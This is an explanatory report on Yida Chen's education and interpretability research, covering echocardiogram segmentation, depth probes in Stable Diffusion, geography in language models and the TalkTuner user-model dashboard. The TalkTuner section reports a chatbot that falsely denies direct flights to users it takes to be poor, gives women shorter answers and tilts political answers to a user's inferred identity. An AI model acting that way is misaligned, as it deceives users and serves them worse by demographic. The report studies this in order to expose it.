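# Yida Chen: education, doctoral research at Harvard and main papers

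## Education, the Harvard lab and the methods Chen uses

Yida Chen is a computer scientist and doctoral researcher at Harvard University who studies what neural networks represent internally, that is, the information a trained model carries in its intermediate calculations. Chen writes on a personal home page that the work aims to make generative AI "more controllable through mechanistic interpretability and internal world models". Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its inner workings, whereas most testing covers only inputs and outputs. A world model is an internal representation of the things the data describe, as opposed to the data's surface statistics. Chen's main papers describe attempts to find representations of scene depth in an image generator, of the location of places in a language model, and of the user's age and other traits in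 a chatbot, and then to change the output by altering those representations.

Several other researchers publish under the same name. Readers can identify the Chen in this report by a GitHub profile that lists both the Harvard lab and KALMUS, film-analysis software from Chen's undergraduate years.

### Undergraduate work at Bucknell

Chen studied computer science and engineering at Bucknell University in Pennsylvania and graduated summa cum laude in 2022. Bucknell awarded Chen the Bucknell Prize in Computer Science and Engineering, which goes to one student in each class year, and two university-wide awards. Chen also received an honorable mention in the Computing Research Association's awards for undergraduate research, for work in medical imaging and film studies.

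Chen's medical work produced two papers for the SPIE Medical Imaging conferences of 2021 and 2022. Chen did the programming and experiments, advised by Joshua Stough of Bucknell and Christopher Haggerty of Columbia University and NewYork-Presbyterian. A Bucknell fellowship for healthcare technology funded the research.

Both papers address a shortage of labels. An echocardiogram is an ultrasound video of the beating heart. Cardiologists use it to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat. To do this, someone has to trace the ventricle at its fullest and at its smallest. The datasets Chen used therefore had hand-drawn outlines for only those two frames of each video. Most segmentation networks, which label each pixel by the part of the heart it belongs to, processed each frame separately and so ignored the heart's motion.

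*Assessing the Generalizability of Temporally-Coherent Echocardiography Video Segmentation* (2021) applied an existing method, CLAS, which trains a network on whole clips using outlines of only the first and last frames. The network segments every frame of a ten-frame clip and estimates how each pixel moves. CLAS uses this motion to carry the first outline forward through the clip and the last outline backward. The shifted outlines then serve as training targets for the frames that nobody traced. Chen trained the network on the CAMUS dataset and then tested it, without further tuning, on a larger clinical dataset, EchoNet-Dynamic. The median error in ejection fraction was 3.5 percentage points on CAMUS and 4.9 on EchoNet-Dynamic, across 1,274 test patients, a fairly small loss of accuracy.

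CLAS needed a person or another program to find the two key frames. *Fully Automated Multi-heartbeat Echocardiography Video Segmentation and Motion Tracking* (2022) removed that step. Chen, Zhang and colleagues say in their talk slides that the new version divides a whole video into 32-frame clips and segments each one. A single pass leaves jumps where two clips meet, so the program shifts the video by one frame, segments it again, does this four times and merges the results. It then uses the changing size of the ventricle to find where each beat starts and ends, and averages the ejection fraction over all the beats it finds.

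The mean error on 1,269 test patients was 5.25 points, against 5.82 for CLAS. The program found no usable beat in seven further patients. Overlap with the hand-drawn outline at the ventricle's fullest rose only from 0.930 to 0.935, where 1 is a perfect match, so the gain was mostly in automation. Individual results also varied widely. According to the slides, the difference between automatic and clinical values was −2.1 ± 12.9 points. That band should hold about 95% of patients, but it is almost 26 points wide, which leaves a lot of room for error in any one diagnosis.

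KALMUS came out of Chen's collaboration with the mathematician Nathan Ryan and the film scholar Eric Faden, both at Bucknell. It is a Python package that measures a film's colours, compares them with those of other films and draws the result as a picture. A fellowship from the Bucknell Humanities Center supported Chen's work on it from November 2019 to May 2021. The *Journal of Open Source Software* published the accompanying paper in 2021, and Bucknell has since used the package in teaching.

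### The Insight + Interaction Lab

Chen entered the Harvard doctoral programme in the autumn of 2022. The year is inferred from the graduation entry on Chen's home page, which mentions a move to Harvard "this fall", and from the commencement of Bucknell's class of 2022 on 22 May, which Thames (2022) reported in *Back-to-back Commencements Honor Bucknell University's Class of 2020 and Class of 2022*. Chen's advisers are Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who co-lead the Insight + Interaction Lab at Harvard's John A. Paulson School of Engineering and Applied Sciences.

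The lab's leaders, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, both came to machine learning from data visualization. According to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Martin Wattenberg*, he earned a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley and worked on some of the earliest interactive journalism at SmartMoney.com. He and Viégas then led IBM's Visual Communication Lab, which built Many Eyes, a public website for making visualizations. They also founded a visualization studio before joining Google, where they started PAIR, a research group on people and AI. Viégas has a doctorate from the MIT Media Lab. According to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Fernanda Viégas*, she holds a chair in computer science at Harvard and is a principal scientist at Google.

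Their best-known pieces make large datasets readable to people with no training. Wind Map (2012), in the collection of the Museum of Modern Art in New York, draws hourly forecasts of the wind over the United States as moving lines. Web Seer shows Google's suggested endings for two half-typed questions side by side, for example "why doesn't he" and "why doesn't she". Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports Viégas's hope that such visualization can also help laypeople understand and control AI. Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, similarly describes the lab's present aim as making the inner workings of language models legible to the people who use them. This partly explains an unusual feature of Chen's research: a finding about a model's internals can become a control on a user's screen. Harvard SEAS's *Research* page lists the lab under human-computer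 interaction.

In the latest record of Chen's position, dated 21 November 2026, the Center for Human-Driven AI Research and Methods (CHARM) at the same Harvard school listed Chen as a PhD student in machine learning interpretability, human-AI interaction and deep learning. No finished dissertation, industry internship or later job appears on that list or on the December 2025 version of the home page. Chen has reviewed papers for the language-processing conferences EMNLP and NAACL and has advised first-year students at Harvard College.

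### Activations and linear probes

In the heart papers, Chen used a neural network as a tool and scored its results. At Harvard, Chen began studying trained networks themselves, which requires different methods.

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, and the numbers in these lists are the network's activations. A large language model may produce several thousand activations for a single word at a single layer. None of them is labeled as standing for depth, latitude or any other property that people have a name for. An internal representation here means a pattern in the activations that carries information about such a property.

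Researchers usually use a linear probe to find a linear representation of a property in a model's activations. They run the model on many inputs for which the property is already known, store the activations, and fit a weighted sum that predicts the property from them, without changing the model. For a numerical property such as latitude, the weighted sum is the prediction, while for a yes-or-no property, another formula turns the sum into a probability.

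In a toy example with invented numbers, a language model has just read the name of a city, and a probe checks one of the model's layers for information on whether the city is coastal. The layer has only three activations. Training the probe on several hundred labelled cities gives these activations weights of 2, −1 and 0, and adds a constant of −0.5. For Barcelona, the activations are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1. For Madrid, they are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, so the score is −0.9. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts these scores into probabilities of 75% and 29% that the city is coastal. With a threshold of 50%, the probe classifies both cities correctly.

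The probe is restricted to a weighted sum because a more powerful one, such as a second neural network, might infer that Barcelona is on the coast from whatever traces of the name remain in the activations. Its success would then be evidence about the probe rather than the model. A weighted sum can compute very little, so if it succeeds, the model probably represents the information in a fairly direct form.

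Even so, high accuracy can mislead. With enough activations, a linear probe can memorise its training examples. Given 4,096 activations and a constant, it can almost always sort 4,097 cities perfectly into two groups chosen by coin toss. Researchers therefore test probes on examples held back from training, and sometimes train a second probe on scrambled labels to see how accurate it is when there is no real pattern to find. A probe may also detect a related property instead of the intended one. If the coastal cities in the sample attract more tourists, a probe that detects tourism will seem to detect coasts. A probe can also sometimes use information that comes from the input rather than from anything the network learned, since even a network with random weights has different activations for different words.

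If the probe passes all of these checks, the information is present at that layer, but we still don't know whether any later part of the model uses it.

### Interventions

To find out, a researcher changes the activations while the model is running and checks the output. The probe's weights give the direction of the change. In the toy case, Madrid's score has to rise by 2.0 to equal Barcelona's. The smallest edit that does this is the list of weights multiplied by 2.0 and divided by the sum of their squares, which is 5. It adds 0.8 to the first activation, subtracts 0.4 from the second and leaves the third unchanged. The researcher asks for, say, a plan for a Saturday in Madrid, and the remaining layers run on the edited numbers.

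Whether a beach appears in the plan depends on the rest of the model. The last two columns of the table show a "beach score" for two imaginary models that share this layer but differ in the next one. Model A subtracts the second activation from the first, while Model B multiplies the third activation by three.

| City | Activations | Probe score | Beach score, model A | Beach score, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
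| Barcelona | 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Madrid | 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 2.1 |
| Madrid, edited | 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

The probe is equally accurate for models A and B because it doesn't use their later layers. The edit moves Madrid's beach score to Barcelona's level in model A, but the score stays at 2.1 in model B because that model doesn't use the two activations that contain the coastal information.

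Real interventions are harder to interpret. An edit that is too large pushes the activations outside the range that occurs in ordinary use, and the output may then change only because the model has stopped working properly. A push along the "coast" direction also shifts whatever is correlated with coasts. A sensible control is a push of the same size in a random direction, which should have much less effect. An edit that fails to change the output is also ambiguous, because the model may rely on a second copy of the information stored elsewhere.

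Even a successful edit does not prove that a model has a world model. Model A might have learned only to mention beaches near the word "Barcelona", and the edit would trigger that habit just as well. The case for a world model is stronger when one edit has several consistent consequences, so that moving a city to the coast also changes its weather, its trade and the route a traveller would take to reach it. How much of this consistency an experiment should have to show is a matter of judgement, and researchers differ on it.

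In describing the geography project, Chen distinguishes between a language model containing spatial information and using it. Earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues had found that language models' activations correlate closely with the places and times described in their inputs. Chen points out that this correlation did not establish a causal link. The follow-up experiment was meant to partly address this by editing a model's spatial representations and measuring its performance on a simple spatial task.

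## Scene depth in image generators and geography in language models

Before the geography project, Chen combined probes and edits in the same way on an image generator. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) asked whether a network trained only on two-dimensional images learns to represent how far away things are, and whether it uses that representation to make an image.

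The title refers to a long-running dispute. Some researchers hold that generative networks only recombine the surface statistics of their training data, such as which words follow which or which pixels occur together. Others think the networks also learn to represent the things the data describes or depicts. In 2022, the lab's Kenneth Li, working with Viégas, Wattenberg and others, found that a network trained only on the moves of Othello games contained a representation of the board. The same question applies to image generators, which may produce a plausible "car in the street" from correlations between words and pixels, or may first form a layout with a near car and a distant street.

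### How Stable Diffusion makes an image

The team chose Stable Diffusion v1, an open-source program that millions of people used to make images from text. Its developers trained it without depth information, whereas a variant of version 2 takes depth maps as an extra input.

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise in a compressed space and removes it step by step. Its two main parts are an autoencoder and a second network, the denoiser. The autoencoder compresses a 512×512-pixel picture into a 64×64 grid with four numbers per cell, a 48-fold reduction, and can expand such a grid back into a picture. The denoiser works only on the compressed grid. During training, the developers added random noise to compressed pictures, and the denoiser learned to predict that noise.

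To make a new image, the program fills the grid with pure noise. The denoiser predicts the noise, and the program removes some of it and feeds the result back into the denoiser. Chen's team used 15 such steps. The prompt influences every step through layers that connect the grid to an encoded version of the text. After the last step, the autoencoder expands the grid into the finished picture.

The denoiser contains convolutional layers, which combine each cell with its close neighbours, and 16 self-attention layers, in which each cell can draw on every other cell. A network probably needs the whole scene to judge depth. The convolutional layers gave weaker results in a preliminary test, so the team concentrated on self-attention.

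### Probing for depth

The team generated 1,000 images, each from its own prompt and starting noise. They discarded explicit sexual and violent content, visibly corrupted images (about a tenth of the total) and pictures without depth, such as black-and-white comic art. They also dropped images in which their labelling program found no main object. This left 617 images, 246 for training the probes and 371 for testing them.

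Nobody can measure distances in a generated scene, so the labels came from two existing programs. TRACER marks the pixels of the most eye-catching object and treats the rest as background. MiDaS estimates the relative depth of every pixel. Both programs labeled the finished images, so a probe at an early step had to predict the layout of an image that was still being generated.

The team trained separate probes for every layer and every step. One layer divides the image into 16×16 cells, with 1,280 activations per cell. The object probe for this layer has 1,280×2 weights, which it uses to compute two weighted sums for each cell, one scoring "background" and the other "object". Interpolation then enlarges the 16×16 grid of paired scores 32 times in each direction, to 512×512. A softmax function turns each pair into probabilities, so that scores of 0.2 and 1.2 make a pixel 73% likely to belong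 to the object. The depth probe needs only one weight per activation, and its enlarged scores are the depth estimates. All 256 cells share the same weights, so the object probe can't learn that main objects tend to stand in the middle unless the activations encode position.

For the object probes, the team measured accuracy with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of pixels that two masks share, divided by the sum of their sizes. If the probe marks 100 pixels, TRACER marks 120, and 88 pixels are in both masks, the Dice coefficient is 2 × 88 / 220 = 0.80. A perfect match scores 1. For depth, they used the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error across pixels. Errors of 0.1 and 0.7 on two pixels give an RMSE of 0.5, more than their plain average of 0.4, because squaring gives large errors more weight. The errors are on MiDaS's relative scale,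 not in metres, so an RMSE here is informative only when compared with another.

| Source of the activations | Dice (higher is better) | RMSE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoiser, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Denoiser with random weights, step 15, best result | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The comparison with a random network rules out the possibility that any large set of activations would give the same result. The autoencoder rows test whether the compressed picture already contains the depth and the denoiser only passes it on.

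Nearly all of the improvement came in the first five steps. In some images the probe outlined the main object at step 2, and in one it recovered the layout of a hotel room by step 5, when the decoded image still looked mostly like static. MiDaS failed on the unfinished image of the room until step 11. This comparison somewhat favors the probes, because MiDaS was trained on clean pictures and has no access to the prompt. The autoencoder's Dice score of 0.15 at step 5 is better evidence that the noisy picture alone doesn't reveal the layout.

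### Moving an object by editing activations

To test whether the denoiser uses this information, the team tried to move the main object in a test image by editing the denoiser's activations. They shifted TRACER's mask of the object by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, roughly a fifth of the picture's width, and generated the image again from the same prompt and noise. In each of the first five denoising steps, they changed the activations at the self-attention layers in the denoiser's second half until the probe's output matched the shifted mask. An optimiser made these changes in small increments, using a gradient to reduce the mismatch, while the probe's weights stayed fixed. The denoiser then continued from the edited activations.

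The team tried five shifted masks on each of the 371 test images, for a total of 1,855 attempts. The masks TRACER produced for the main object in the new pictures had a median Dice score of 0.69 with the shifted masks. Without any edit, the median was 0.46, well above zero because a large object still overlaps its old position after a shift of this size. For depth, the team shifted the entire depth map and edited all the self-attention layers in the first three steps. The median RMSE between the shifted map and the new picture's map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original picture.

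Since the prompt and the noise were the same, the edit must have caused the difference. An edit of equal size in a random direction would have been a stricter control than an unedited image, but a random edit would be very unlikely to put the object where the shifted mask placed it. Edits late in the process could not effectively move an object, which also fits the probe results. In a smaller test, the team pasted a second object into the depth map and moved it farther away. A second object appeared in the picture and receded, sometimes going out of focus. This test has no statistics because the team had to prepare the maps by hand.

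It would be hard to explain these results if the denoiser assembled its images patch by patch without any overall layout.

The evidence is still narrow and comes from one model. TRACER and MiDaS both supplied the training labels and scored the edited pictures, so any systematic error in them would affect both the labels and the scores. The filtering removed 383 of the 1,000 images, including the corrupted ones, where it would be most interesting to know whether the internal layout had also failed. Relative depth from a single viewpoint is also a modest kind of world model, since it doesn't include the hidden sides of objects, such as the back of a car.

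Kim, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *DAG*, independently found depth in another diffusion model at about the same time. They wanted to correct images with implausible geometry. Their depth predictor was a small neural network that used activations from several layers, and it too worked early in the process. During generation, they compared an estimate from five blocks of the diffusion model with a weaker one from a single block, and adjusted the image to make the two agree. Chen and colleagues showed that a weighted sum of activations is enough to predict depth in Stable Diffusion, and the success of a nonlinear predictor doesn't mean that the representation is nonlinear. The edits by Chen and colleagues could also steer a picture towards a depth map chosen in advance, whereas Kim's method only made the model's own estimates more consistent.

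### Geography: a map or a correlation

The dispute resumed in October 2023, this time over language models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through Meta's Llama-2 language models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. On places not used to train the probes, the predictions accounted for 88% of the variation in the coordinates for the smallest model (R² = 0.88) and 91% for the largest (R² = 0.91).

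Gurnee and Tegmark saw that this could mislead if a model represented only which country a place is in, because the probe could then learn where each country lies. To test this, they left whole countries out of the probes' training data. The probes did worse on these countries but still far better than chance, and tended to put them in the right direction but the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a real spatial representation. They also found single neurons that track location, but only conjectured that the model uses such representations as part of a larger world model.

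The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the data but rejected the conclusion. He argued that texts mention Dallas and Austin together because both are in Texas, and that researchers had extracted rough geography from such patterns long before large language models. He called this sort of correlation "no substitute for a map" and noted that the probes had placed some North American cities in the Atlantic. Marcus also quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who proposed asking the model for the distance between a misplaced city and a correctly placed one. If the answer didn't reflect the misplacement, Davis argued, the model wasn't using the supposed map. He bet at very long odds that the answer wouldn't reflect it. He added that the probes treated longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees, with no sign that the ends meet.

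*More than Correlation* (December 2023) examined whether language models use their internal representations of geography. Chen, Yixian Gan, Sijia Li, Li Yao and Xiaohan Zhao, all at Harvard, listed themselves alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what. They gave two fairly small models, DeBERTa-v2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion, city names from the 100 countries with the most cities in their dataset.

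In their first test, they measured without a probe how far apart each pair of countries was in the activations, then compared the ranking of these distances with that of the real distances. The average rank correlation was only about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they called these findings "not highly robust or conclusive".

The probes did better, with accuracy levelling off around the 12th layer. For some of them the group replaced the usual squared error in degrees with the distance over the Earth's surface. For latitudes φ₁ and φ₂, longitudes λ₁ and λ₂ and a globe of radius r, the distance is

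d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²((φ₁ − φ₂)/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²((λ₁ − λ₂)/2) )

Subtraction puts two points on the equator at 179° east and 179° west 358 degrees apart, but this formula correctly gives about 220 kilometres. Trained with it, the probe placed each country's cities in roughly the right territory, whereas squared error had produced shapeless clusters. The change affects only how the probe learns, so it only partly addresses Davis's complaint about longitude, because the model's own representation might still have a seam. The October 2024 post *There is a globe in your LLM* describes a more direct approach, using probes that predict a landmark's position in three dimensions, where there is no seam.

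Unlike Gurnee and Tegmark, the group found that nonlinear probes clearly outperformed linear ones, especially on GPT-Neo. Part of that gain may come from computation in the probes rather than from the language models' representations.

The group then trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer, and altered the activations in an earlier layer. Edits that moved the probe's prediction closer to the city's true location made the classifier more accurate, edits that moved it further away reduced accuracy, and random noise made no difference. When they shifted Tokyo's predicted location towards Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change its answer.

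The last test, on GPT-Neo, did not use the classifier. The model had to complete a sentence stating which country a city is in. *More than Correlation* reports that edits towards the true location raised accuracy by 0.0018, or less than a fifth of a percentage point, while edits away from it reduced accuracy almost to zero. The group attributed the small gain from better coordinates to the model already being close to its best.

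A less favourable explanation is that an edit that reduces the probe's error can do little more once the error is small, while an edit that increases it can continue for all 80 rounds and may simply break the model. The gain is statistically reliable but tiny. The task is also a problem, because a question about countries can't distinguish a map from a set of country labels. Moving Tokyo's coordinates towards Argentina may simply strengthen the label "Argentina". The group answered part of Marcus's objection by showing that directions correlated with location can affect the output, but they did not run Davis's distance test, which would have come closer to showing a map.

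### Spatial representations in newer models

Researchers have since run similar studies on newer, larger models than Stable Diffusion v1 and GPT-Neo. In the closest follow-up on depth, *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025), Huang, Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to recover depth, camera positions and 3D points from the activations of video generators. On large, cluttered scenes, the activations of one generator, WAN2.1-14B, gave a point error of 1.05, compared with 1.38 for Fast3R, a model built specifically for 3D reconstruction. The best activations came from middle layers at early, but not the very first, denoising steps, much as in Chen's work.

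Their results also show why depth alone is limited evidence. DINOv2, an image model that processed each frame separately, did fairly well on depth but poorly when the probe had to place points from several frames in one shared space. The video generators passed this harder test. However, the test measures what a probe can recover, and the probe is much more powerful than a weighted sum. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes the internal representations of diffusion transformers, the design behind many newer generators, as still much less well understood.

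Models that answer questions about pictures seem to represent space with less depth. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026), Kang, Hongqiao Chen of Caltech (not Yida Chen) and colleagues found linear codes for an object's position in 11 such models. Editing these codes reversed the model's left-or-right answer in about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for noise of the same size. In one model, LLaVA 1.5, changing the code for height also changed its answers about what was in front and what was behind.

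On geography, Marcus's point about correlations has held up well. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that record which words occur near each other. These alone gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates. Vectors for specific Wikipedia entries reached 0.79, against about 0.9 for Llama-2-7B on the same places. Llama-2 was much more precise, with a median error of 758 kilometres against 2,448. But Barenholtz also calculated that giving every place the average coordinates of its country produces an R² of 0.96, higher than Llama-2's. A high R² on a world map therefore requires little more than knowing which country each place is in, which is also the weakness of Chen's country tests. Barenholtz did not examine causal evidence.

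Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why text should produce a map. They assume that how often two place names occur together, relative to how common each is, depends only on the distance between the places. Word-vector models learn the dominant patterns in a table of such co-occurrences, and the group proved that under this symmetry the patterns are long and short waves across the map. A linear probe can approximate latitude or longitude with a weighted sum of these waves, and each shorter wave sharpens the result. On this account, it is misleading to contrast "surface statistics" with a "map", because the statistics already have the shape of the map. How a model uses the map remains an open question.

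Some of this geographic information reaches the output. For the August 2025 blog post *how does a blind model see the earth*, the author asked many models whether each point on a grid of coordinates was land or water. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model answered "land" everywhere. As models got larger, maps of their answers showed smooth blobs and then recognisable continents, which doesn't look like the recall of memorised cities. Evidence from inside the models is more mixed. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, used probes and edits and concluded that language models represent and use the positions of objects in a described scene. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, found that such information affects the answers of Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models but peaks in the middle layers and fades before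 the last ones. Their probe for relative position reached an R² of at most 0.38. On distances, the subject of Davis's bet, *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) offers only preliminary results on how models process phrases such as "near" and "miles from".

The most complete evidence that a network uses an internal map comes from a much narrower model. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The best one made legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its output was incoherent, and they concluded that it had not learned the city's layout. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same model's internals and found accurate representations of the intersections and the streets between them. When they changed the taxi's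 encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, the model chose the move that would reach the destination from there. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

The illegal turns came instead from interference between intersections, thousands of which the model stores in overlapping patterns of activations. On long, unusual routes, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can override it. In one common type of failure, removing this interference cut the probability of an illegal move by 80%. The taxi model, at least, makes illegal moves despite having an accurate map, whereas Marcus had cited illegal chess moves as a sign that a language model has no proper model of the board.

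## How a chatbot represents its user: the TalkTuner project

A chatbot receives only text, but the text contains clues about its writer that the chatbot can use when it answers. In the TalkTuner project, Chen and colleagues tried to find one chatbot's internal representation of the person it is talking to, which they call a user model. They edited this model and built an interface that shows it to the user.

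Weaver traces the project to 2023, when Viégas tested ChatGPT's Portuguese by asking what she should wear to a fancy work event. ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her with masculine forms, then switched to feminine ones when she suggested a dress. She and Wattenberg wondered whether the system had an internal model of gender and what else it might be inferring.

Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *The System Model and the User Model*, proposed that advanced AI systems should have dashboards, as other complicated devices do. They conjectured that the two most important things to display would often be the system's model of its user and its model of itself. They presented the essay as speculative. In November 2023, Viégas told an audience that "nothing like this exists today", according to Harvard Magazine.

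The prototype followed in June 2024. Chen's home page lists the paper, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, and its code. Chen is the first author and has eleven co-authors, including Viégas and Wattenberg. Chen also wrote the project's web page, and Catherine Yeh, another co-author, made the demonstration video.

### Detecting a user's traits

The team worked with LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot from Meta with 13 billion parameters. Meta had released the model's weights, so outside researchers could read and edit its activations, which they cannot do with ChatGPT.

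To train linear probes, the team needed conversations with users whose traits they knew. They had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 such conversations by playing users with a given trait. The conversations covered age (child, adolescent, adult or older adult), gender (male or female), three levels of education, and socioeconomic status (lower, middle or upper). The team first included non-binary users but dropped the category because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

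At the end of each conversation, the team added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is". They trained "reading probes" on the model's activations at that point, where it has to draw on whatever it has inferred about the user. The best accuracy for each trait was between 0.94 and 0.98. The team took this as evidence that LLaMa2Chat represents its users' traits internally.

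That conclusion is less secure than it appears from the figures, because the conversations were synthetic. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested a simple classifier on the same conversations. It used no language model, only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. The table compares its accuracy with that of the reading probes and the control probes, a second set that the TalkTuner team used to change the user model.

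| Trait | Always guessing the most common category | Word-frequency classifier | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The classifier did about as well as the reading probes on every trait. It did no worse when Garg removed the chatbot's replies, so the clues were in what the simulated users wrote. When Garg trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by LLaMa2Chat, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so it had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes such characters.

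In the diffusion project, a comparison with a randomly weighted network had ruled out a similar objection, but in TalkTuner the wording of the conversations is enough to explain the probes' accuracy. A model asked to play a child, for example, will probably mention homework and playgrounds. Garg concludes that the accuracies don't show whether LLaMa2Chat has a user model. To settle the matter with probes, researchers would need conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the trait.

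### Changing the user model

The stronger evidence comes from interventions. While the model was answering, the team replaced the activations at a layer with

x̂ + N·v̂

where x̂ is the original list of activations, v̂ is a probe's list of weights for the desired category, such as "upper class", and N sets the strength of the edit. The edit to Madrid in the earlier toy example had the same form, with N = 0.4. Chen's team set N to 8 and edited layers 20 to 29 of the model's 40. They left the text of the conversation unchanged.

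The probes that best controlled the chatbot's answers were less accurate at reading the user's traits. Reading probes learn from activations that follow an added sentence about the user, which an ordinary chat doesn't contain. The team therefore trained separate control probes on activations at the end of the user's own message, just before the model starts to answer. They tested both kinds on 30 questions per trait, with GPT-4 judging whether each edit had worked. The control probes succeeded on 93 to 100% of the questions and the reading probes on 80 to 93%. The gap on a single trait may be only a few questions, and the judge was itself a language model.

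The best-known example is a question about flights from Los Angeles to Hawaii. LLaMa2Chat's answer included both direct and connecting flights when the user model was set to high socioeconomic status, but falsely stated that there were no direct flights when the status was set to low. Harvard Magazine described an early version of the test, by a graduate student it did not name, with Boston as the starting point. The false answer left out an option without any indication to the user, whereas a travel agent might reasonably just show the cheaper flights first to a customer on a tight budget.

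The team also varied the strength of the edit, N. As they increased N for "upper class", the model recommended steadily more expensive New York apartments and cars. This gradual change is harder to dismiss as the effect of a broken model than a single changed answer would be.

These results show that the control probes' directions influence what the model writes, but it is less certain that they represent the user. The simulated rich users probably talked about expensive things, so a push towards "upper class" might simply make expensive things more likely in any answer. One test would be to set the user to "upper class" and compare the model's advice for the user with its advice on a present for a friend with little money. If the model represents the user, the edit should change the advice for the user more.

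The experiments also cover only one model and treat the four traits as independent, with a separate probe for each. In reality the traits are related, since few children have degrees and income tends to rise with education. Editing one trait may therefore alter the others.

### The dashboard and its first users

TalkTuner puts a dashboard beside an ordinary chat window. After each turn, the probes calculate how likely each category is, and the dashboard shows the results as confidence levels. The user can raise or lower a category and have the chatbot rewrite its last answer. Weaver writes that "Hi, how are you?" may move the estimated age from child to adolescent or adult, and that mentioning a transistor radio may move it to older adult. Weaver also lists race among the displayed traits, but the published system had no probe for it.

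Nineteen people tried three versions: the chat window alone, the window with a dashboard they could only read, and the full system with controls. After six turns, the user model was right 78% of the time on average for age, gender and education. The probes had been trained only on invented people, so this first test on real users partly addresses the concern about synthetic data. But the sample was small and highly educated. A probe that always predicted the highest level of education would score well on that trait in such a group, so 78% is less impressive than it would be in a more varied one. The team did not check socioeconomic status, the trait behind the Hawaii example, against the participants' real circumstances.

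The user model was also less accurate for women, at 58.6% over all turns compared with 70.4% for men. With 19 participants, a few unusual conversations could account for much of this gap, but a similar gap in a commercial product would mean that women more often received answers based on wrong assumptions about them.

Eight participants were surprised that a user model existed or that it was so accurate. Seven said the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent, and eleven enjoyed it and wanted to use it again. Participants trusted the chatbot more when the dashboard described them correctly and less when the controls exposed bias. Some found that the chatbot gave shorter and less detailed answers to women than to men. Another asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and received an eight-day plan after changing the socioeconomic status setting.

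That loss of trust arguably counts in the dashboard's favour, because nobody could have noticed the two missing days without comparing answers to the same request under two user models.

Some participants disliked being profiled at all. One described an "uncomfortable element to thinking that AI is analyzing who I am", but another preferred a visible, adjustable user model to an invisible one. One participant pointed out that a person with little money might not enjoy having to mark themselves as "low" in the controls.

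### The argument for public dashboards

Interpretability researchers usually build tools for other researchers. In her December 2024 talk *AI Dashboard Design*, Viégas argued that the field can make neural networks safer and more effective only if lay users can also understand its results. She reasons that chatbots adapt their answers to users without notice. She has cited an experiment in which a chatbot gave answers favoring smaller government after the researchers introduced themselves as a conservative man, and bigger government after they introduced themselves as a liberal woman. A person who sees only one of these answers may think it is neutral, and displaying the politics that the system has inferred would at least warn them.

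Viégas and Wattenberg again called for visual instruments in *Dashboards for AI* (2025), arguing that they can promote transparency and trust. They also presented the interface at Harvard in March 2025. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *How Do AI Chatbots See Us?* (2025), they argued there that this kind of transparency can make work with AI safer, more effective and more enjoyable.

Trust is an imperfect measure of a dashboard's success, because people may trust a system more for having one, whether or not they act on the readings. *Neural Transparency* (2025) studied people designing emotional-support chatbots, who used a display that predicted the chatbot's personality from its activations. The designers had consistently misjudged how their instructions would turn out. They liked the display, and it increased their trust, but it did not change their behaviour in the ways the researchers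 had expected.

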